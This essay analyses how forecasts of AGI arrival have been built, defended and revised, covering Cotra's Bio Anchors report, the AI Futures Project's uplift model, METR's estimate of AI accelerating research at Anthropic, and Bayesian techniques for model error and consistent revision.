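Specialists' forecasts about AI were more accurate than superforecasters' in 2022, and AI Digest's volunteers did better than most of the LEAP panel in 2025. The volunteers' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, while most of the panel, answering more than half a year later, expected less than 32% at the end of 2026. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies did well too, provided that readers expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

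Little of this was knowable in advance. Goldman's advice to rely on track records would have pointed to the superforecasters in 2022. AI Digest's volunteers were mostly junior people recruited through a newsletter and social media. Company leaders had an obvious incentive to be optimistic, and their best-known predictions have often failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted four misses among the five prominent predictions it had settled by September, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the loudest claims, so this isn't a fair sample of what leaders say, but it is roughly what a newspaper reader would have seen.

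A reader could have known that trends in computing tend to continue, as Albright had said in 2002, and that a group's median forecast is usually more accurate than its members' forecasts. But in early 2025 there were two trends to choose between, a slower one up to 2024 and a faster one since. Todd often put his forecast halfway between them, as averaging quantiles would, and AI progress followed the faster one. A linear pool of the two would have kept half of the probability on the faster trend.

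The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he has, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

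## How published timelines were built and defended

Most forecasters who give a date for AGI explain little of how they reached it, but a few have published their whole calculation. Two of the most detailed are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* and a model that the AI Futures Project has revised several times this year. Readers can therefore see which assumptions made each distribution wide or narrow and which ones failed.

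### From brains to dates

Cotra, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she needed to know how much computation the training would take and how fast available computation was growing.

She estimated the first by comparison with biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about a billion seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in growing up. This was her lowest "anchor". That much computation can't have been enough by itself, since GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had already taken about 10²³ operations to train and was nowhere near AGI. Her highest anchor was all the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history,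 more than 10⁴⁰ operations.

The anchors she trusted most lay in between. For these, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain and is trained on as much data as a network of that size seems to need. The amount of data depends on how long the system has to act before it learns whether it did well, so she made separate versions for periods ranging from seconds to years. She gave these versions 65% of the weight, the other anchors 25%, and the possibility that none of the anchors was high enough 10%.

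For each anchor, Cotra worked out when the largest affordable training run would reach the required size. The date depended on trends in spending on AI, the price of computation, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. Together, these trends implied the effective computation available for training would grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, each extra factor of ten takes 1.8 years, so the lowest and highest anchors give dates almost 29 years apart. She also expected growth to slow eventually, which pushed the later dates further out.

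The overall forecast was a weighted average of the anchors' probability distributions. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and a little under 80% by 2100, so its 80% interval began in 2031 and extended past 2100.

### A wide range around an irrelevant number

Yudkowsky thought this width didn't help, because the numbers in the middle had nothing to do with the question. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he compares the report to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

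In the dialogue, an imaginary Moravec offers to widen his forecast to 2000 to 2020. He says he might be wrong about the brain by a factor of a thousand, but computers improve that much in ten years. Yudkowsky rejects this range too. He argues that the computation needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building it, and we can't learn that from facts about the brain. He adds that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts.

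He had made the same kind of mistake. At 19, he predicted that AI would transcend human intelligence by 2020. He is glad he was plainly wrong, because it made him notice the mistake. If he had put what he calls "dignifiedly wide Very Serious probability distributions" around the same bad medians, he might have escaped embarrassment.

This seems right as a point about evidence. Most people would expect AGI to arrive in an interval from 2031 to beyond 2100, so its arrival in that period wouldn't show that brain comparisons work.

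Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that he used the anchors mainly as loose bounds. This use assumes only that it would be surprising if AGI still hadn't arrived long after training runs had passed most of the anchors, not that AGI will arrive as soon as a training run reaches a particular size. A new method that needed much less computation would only make the date earlier.

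Karnofsky's reply defends the late end of the distribution better than the median. If existing methods have a 50% chance of producing AGI by 2052, and unforeseen methods have an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 65% (1 − 0.5 × 0.7). Anyone who treats the anchors as an upper bound should therefore have an earlier median than Cotra's.

### Which inputs were wrong

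Alexander reviewed the forecast this year in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that the strange-looking anchors had done little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days, would barely have changed the result. The main error was underestimating the growth of effective computation, which was 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025. This was mostly because Cotra had assumed algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold a year, when it was actually threefold.

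A sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time and recalculates the answer, makes the difference clear. The table assumes that AGI needed a trillion times more effective computation than GPT-3 and that growth stays constant. (Cotra's own median was ten years later than the first row, partly because she expected growth to slow.)

| Input changed | Growth per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
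| AGI needs ten times more computation | 3.6-fold | 2043 |
| Actual growth in computation | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Actual algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Both actual rates | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years, while the error in algorithmic progress moves it by nine. Yet most of the spread in the report's forecast came from uncertainty about the requirement. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the report for treating core inputs such as algorithmic progress as single numbers instead of distributions.

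Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She thought progress towards transformative AI would probably be slower, so she lowered the figure. If she had instead given a one in three chance each to 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and threefold progress a year, the calculation in the table would have given dates of 2042, 2038 and 2033.

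When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 version of the model by Davidson, the median forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging, since correcting two inputs brought the median in line with current opinion. But current opinion could be wrong, and AGI hasn't arrived, so the corrected model hasn't been tested. The correction only shows that the method failed because of those two inputs, not because of the anchors for which many people dismissed it.

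### How the AI Futures Project makes a distribution

The AI Futures Project's model also converts computation into dates, but it simulates AI speeding up its own development. Each author gives a probability distribution for every uncertain input. The software draws a value from each distribution, simulates the future that follows, and records when AI reaches each milestone. It repeats this many times, and the model's probability that AI reaches a milestone by a given date is the share of runs in which it does.

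One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally estimated its arrival date from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing the engineers, or whether any finite length does. They therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each author chose how much weight to give the three methods.

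Their favourite method, uplift, has a simple version with three inputs. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder, and uplift minus one doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With these inputs, reaching the target would take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts it in May 2028.

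| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32, not 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 4, not 2 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04, not 2 | Spring 2030 |

Present uplift matters most, and it is hard to measure. The figure of 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of METR's estimates from a study that METR thinks was biased downwards.

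Kokotajlo's choice of doubling time is a rare documented case of a forecaster deferring to others on a model input. His reading of the Anthropic surveys gave about 3.5 months, but he raised it to five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, felt the true figure was longer. The change moved his date six months later under the formula.

The authors' final forecasts included their own adjustments to the model, and they differed far more in width than in their medians.

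| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% interval spans just over three years and Lifland's spans 43. They used the same software and the same three methods, so each has to justify his interval's width by his own inputs and adjustments, not by the method.

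The three methods gave similar dates, and the authors took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. The agreement was weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods and could have made the same mistake in each.

### The November revision

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

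Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. (Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.) Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, had put the probability of this speed-up at under 4%.

On 10 November, all the authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he expected it sooner than the others did.

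The figure that caused the change is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the estimated overall speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold if other companies' models are included. If AI accounts for 80% of the effect, its contribution could be from 1.1-fold to 2.3-fold, and is 1.3-fold with the other companies included. The event to which the model assigned a probability below 4% may therefore not have happened.

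Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it implies very large gains for individual researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she reasons that progress also comes from companies using more computation each year, so doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labour and computation for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

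Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which fits, though people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Under the simple formula, an uplift of 10 in November would bring the Automated Coder forward to April 2027, even with Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 report put the median for a less demanding milestone in 2052.

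### Evidence from elsewhere

By contrast, Google DeepMind had reported in October that it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that he called AI's contribution to building its successors a significant factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a good deal to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, for example if progress is also getting harder. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it rests on measurements, whereas an executive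 has reasons to praise his company's methods.

DeepMind's steady pace doesn't refute METR's estimate, because the date of the first superhuman AI researcher depends on the fastest company. But it makes it more likely that part of Anthropic's acceleration was temporary or resulted from how METR measured it.

Ord had objected to this style of forecast in his July interview with Wiblin. He doubted that coding was the main obstacle in AI research, which also involves choosing experiments, noticing conceptual problems and inventing new designs. Even if AI learned to do all of this, he thought progress might level off as the problems became harder. METR later found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against his view in the short run. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic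 redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

Since the METR report, well-informed people have disagreed less than their reputations suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Erdil how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said more than 50% and Erdil said about 20%, and they agreed the difference was not huge. If this happens before 2029, the result will favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by at least 2.5 to one. If it doesn't, and Kokotajlo meant only slightly more than 50%, the result will favour Erdil's forecast by about 1.6 to one.

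### Running the method from an earlier year

A forecaster can test a method without waiting for the predicted date by applying it as of a past year, using only the information available then. Moravec's forecast is effectively such a test of the simplest brain comparison, and the comparison failed. A fair test of Cotra's method would have to use her training anchors, but a forecaster in 1988 would have had little basis for estimating how much data a neural network needs.

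The uplift method is easier to test. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Starting from 1.25, uplift would reach only 1.7 in that time with a five-month doubling time, and 2 with a 3.5-month one. Kokotajlo could fairly reply that staff exaggerate, and he put the true uplift in August at only 2. But if they exaggerate by a constant factor, the doubling time is the same, so the survey trend can be too fast only if the exaggeration grew or the period was unusual. The authors thought the period was unusual because one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the long-term trend.

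The group has also graded its earlier work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. But by November they believed that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. So using the grades to delay every date in the scenario would have made its forecast of research speed-up worse. Grading early predictions is most informative when they cover the quantity that drives the final date.

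### Probability for a wrong model

When an observation is unlikely according to a model, either the observation or the model may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 70% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the August figure of 4% should then have given only a 16% chance that the speed-up was real. Lifland and colleagues instead accepted the estimate and looked for faults in their model, but reached no firm conclusions about what had gone wrong. They evidently doubted the model more than its output reflected.

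They could have quantified that doubt in advance. Suppose they had given the model a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and a 1.7-fold speed-up a 25% chance if it was and a 4% chance if it wasn't. The overall probability of the speed-up would have been 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 25%, or 8.2%. If the speed-up is real, the chance that the model is badly wrong rises from 20% to 61%.

For one of the November forecasts, the authors took the August model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later. Filtering this way is valid if the model is right, but the evidence used to filter the futures is also evidence that the model is wrong. The authors' simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to the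 middle of 2028, depend less on the model.

Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that her model was wrong ("none of the anchors"), but this could only make her forecast later, and her actual error was forecasting AI too late. If she had also reserved 10% for AI arriving sooner than her method implied, and given that case a 50% chance of AI by 2031, her overall probability of AI by 2031 would have risen from 10% to 14%.

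### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Under the Reflection principle, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she expects to be more confident next month, she should therefore be more confident now.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. METR is about to publish its report, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will raise her probability to 60%. Her current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after reading the report, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. That average is at least 48% (80% of 60%), even if the report would otherwise lower her probability to zero, so 40% is too low.

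Mowshowitz accuses many forecasters of this mistake. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), he asks what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before the report appeared, and the companies had been saying for months that research was accelerating. He changed his own forecast only slightly, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

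A large revision doesn't prove that the forecaster broke the rule, though, because she may have seen evidence she had thought unlikely. Suppose in August she gave the milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and thought there was a 4% chance she would see evidence that raised her estimate to 60%. Her estimate would have to fall only to 23.5% in the other 96% of cases for the average to stay at 25%.

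A run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April. By August it was November 2027. But the group's dates had moved later during 2025, so the direction was hard to predict over the longer period.

Cotra's record is a clearer warning. In January, she forecast the length of software task that AI would complete half the time by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March, METR's estimate of this length had reached about 12 hours, up from five a few months earlier. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she judged her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026). A forecaster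 who keeps underestimating the same thing should expect to do so again, and can raise the next forecast to compensate.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as the technology arriving by 2033. A median date can move later without inconsistency, because each year without the technology rules out the earliest dates.

### The chance given no earlier arrival

A timeline also implies what the forecaster will believe if the technology still hasn't arrived by a given date. Ord's essay for Forethought gave Kokotajlo's early-2026 probabilities by US presidential term as 28%, 35% and 13%, with 24% for everything later. To find the chance in each term given no earlier arrival, we divide its probability by what is left at the start of the term:

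- current term: 28/100 = 28%
- next term: 35/72 = 49%
- the term after: 13/37 = 35%

Part of the rise from 28% to 49% is due to the current term having less than three years left when Ord published the essay in March 2026. At the same yearly rate, a full four-year term would have had a 37% chance. The implied hazard rates are about 11% a year until January 2029, 15% a year in the next term and 10% a year in the term after that. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile is later than 2050, so the average rate from 2037 to 2050 must be below 7% a year.

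Slower growth in the inputs to AI could explain why the chance of success falls after 2033, even though AI will presumably be better then than it is today. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computation, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in both computation and the number of researchers to slow. If most of the fast growth happens before 2033, most of the chance of success might come before then too.

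A forecaster could also treat a long wait as evidence that current methods are inadequate. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that they are good enough. If they are, the chance of arrival is 36% in the current term, 72% in the next and 83% in the one after, each given no earlier arrival. If they aren't, the chance is only 10% per term. Combining the two cases gives almost exactly Kokotajlo's figures. The overall chance falls in the third term because, by January 2033, two terms without arrival have reduced the probability that current methods are good enough from 70% to 34%.

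Either belief would justify the shape, and a forecaster can check what each implies against her own expectations. Under the second, if AGI hasn't arrived by January 2033, she must conclude that current methods have probably failed, even if AI has improved every year and the next breakthrough looks close. If she expects that she would still give the following term a 49% chance of AGI, she should change her forecast now, raising that term from 13% to 18% and lowering everything after January 2037 from 24% to 19%.
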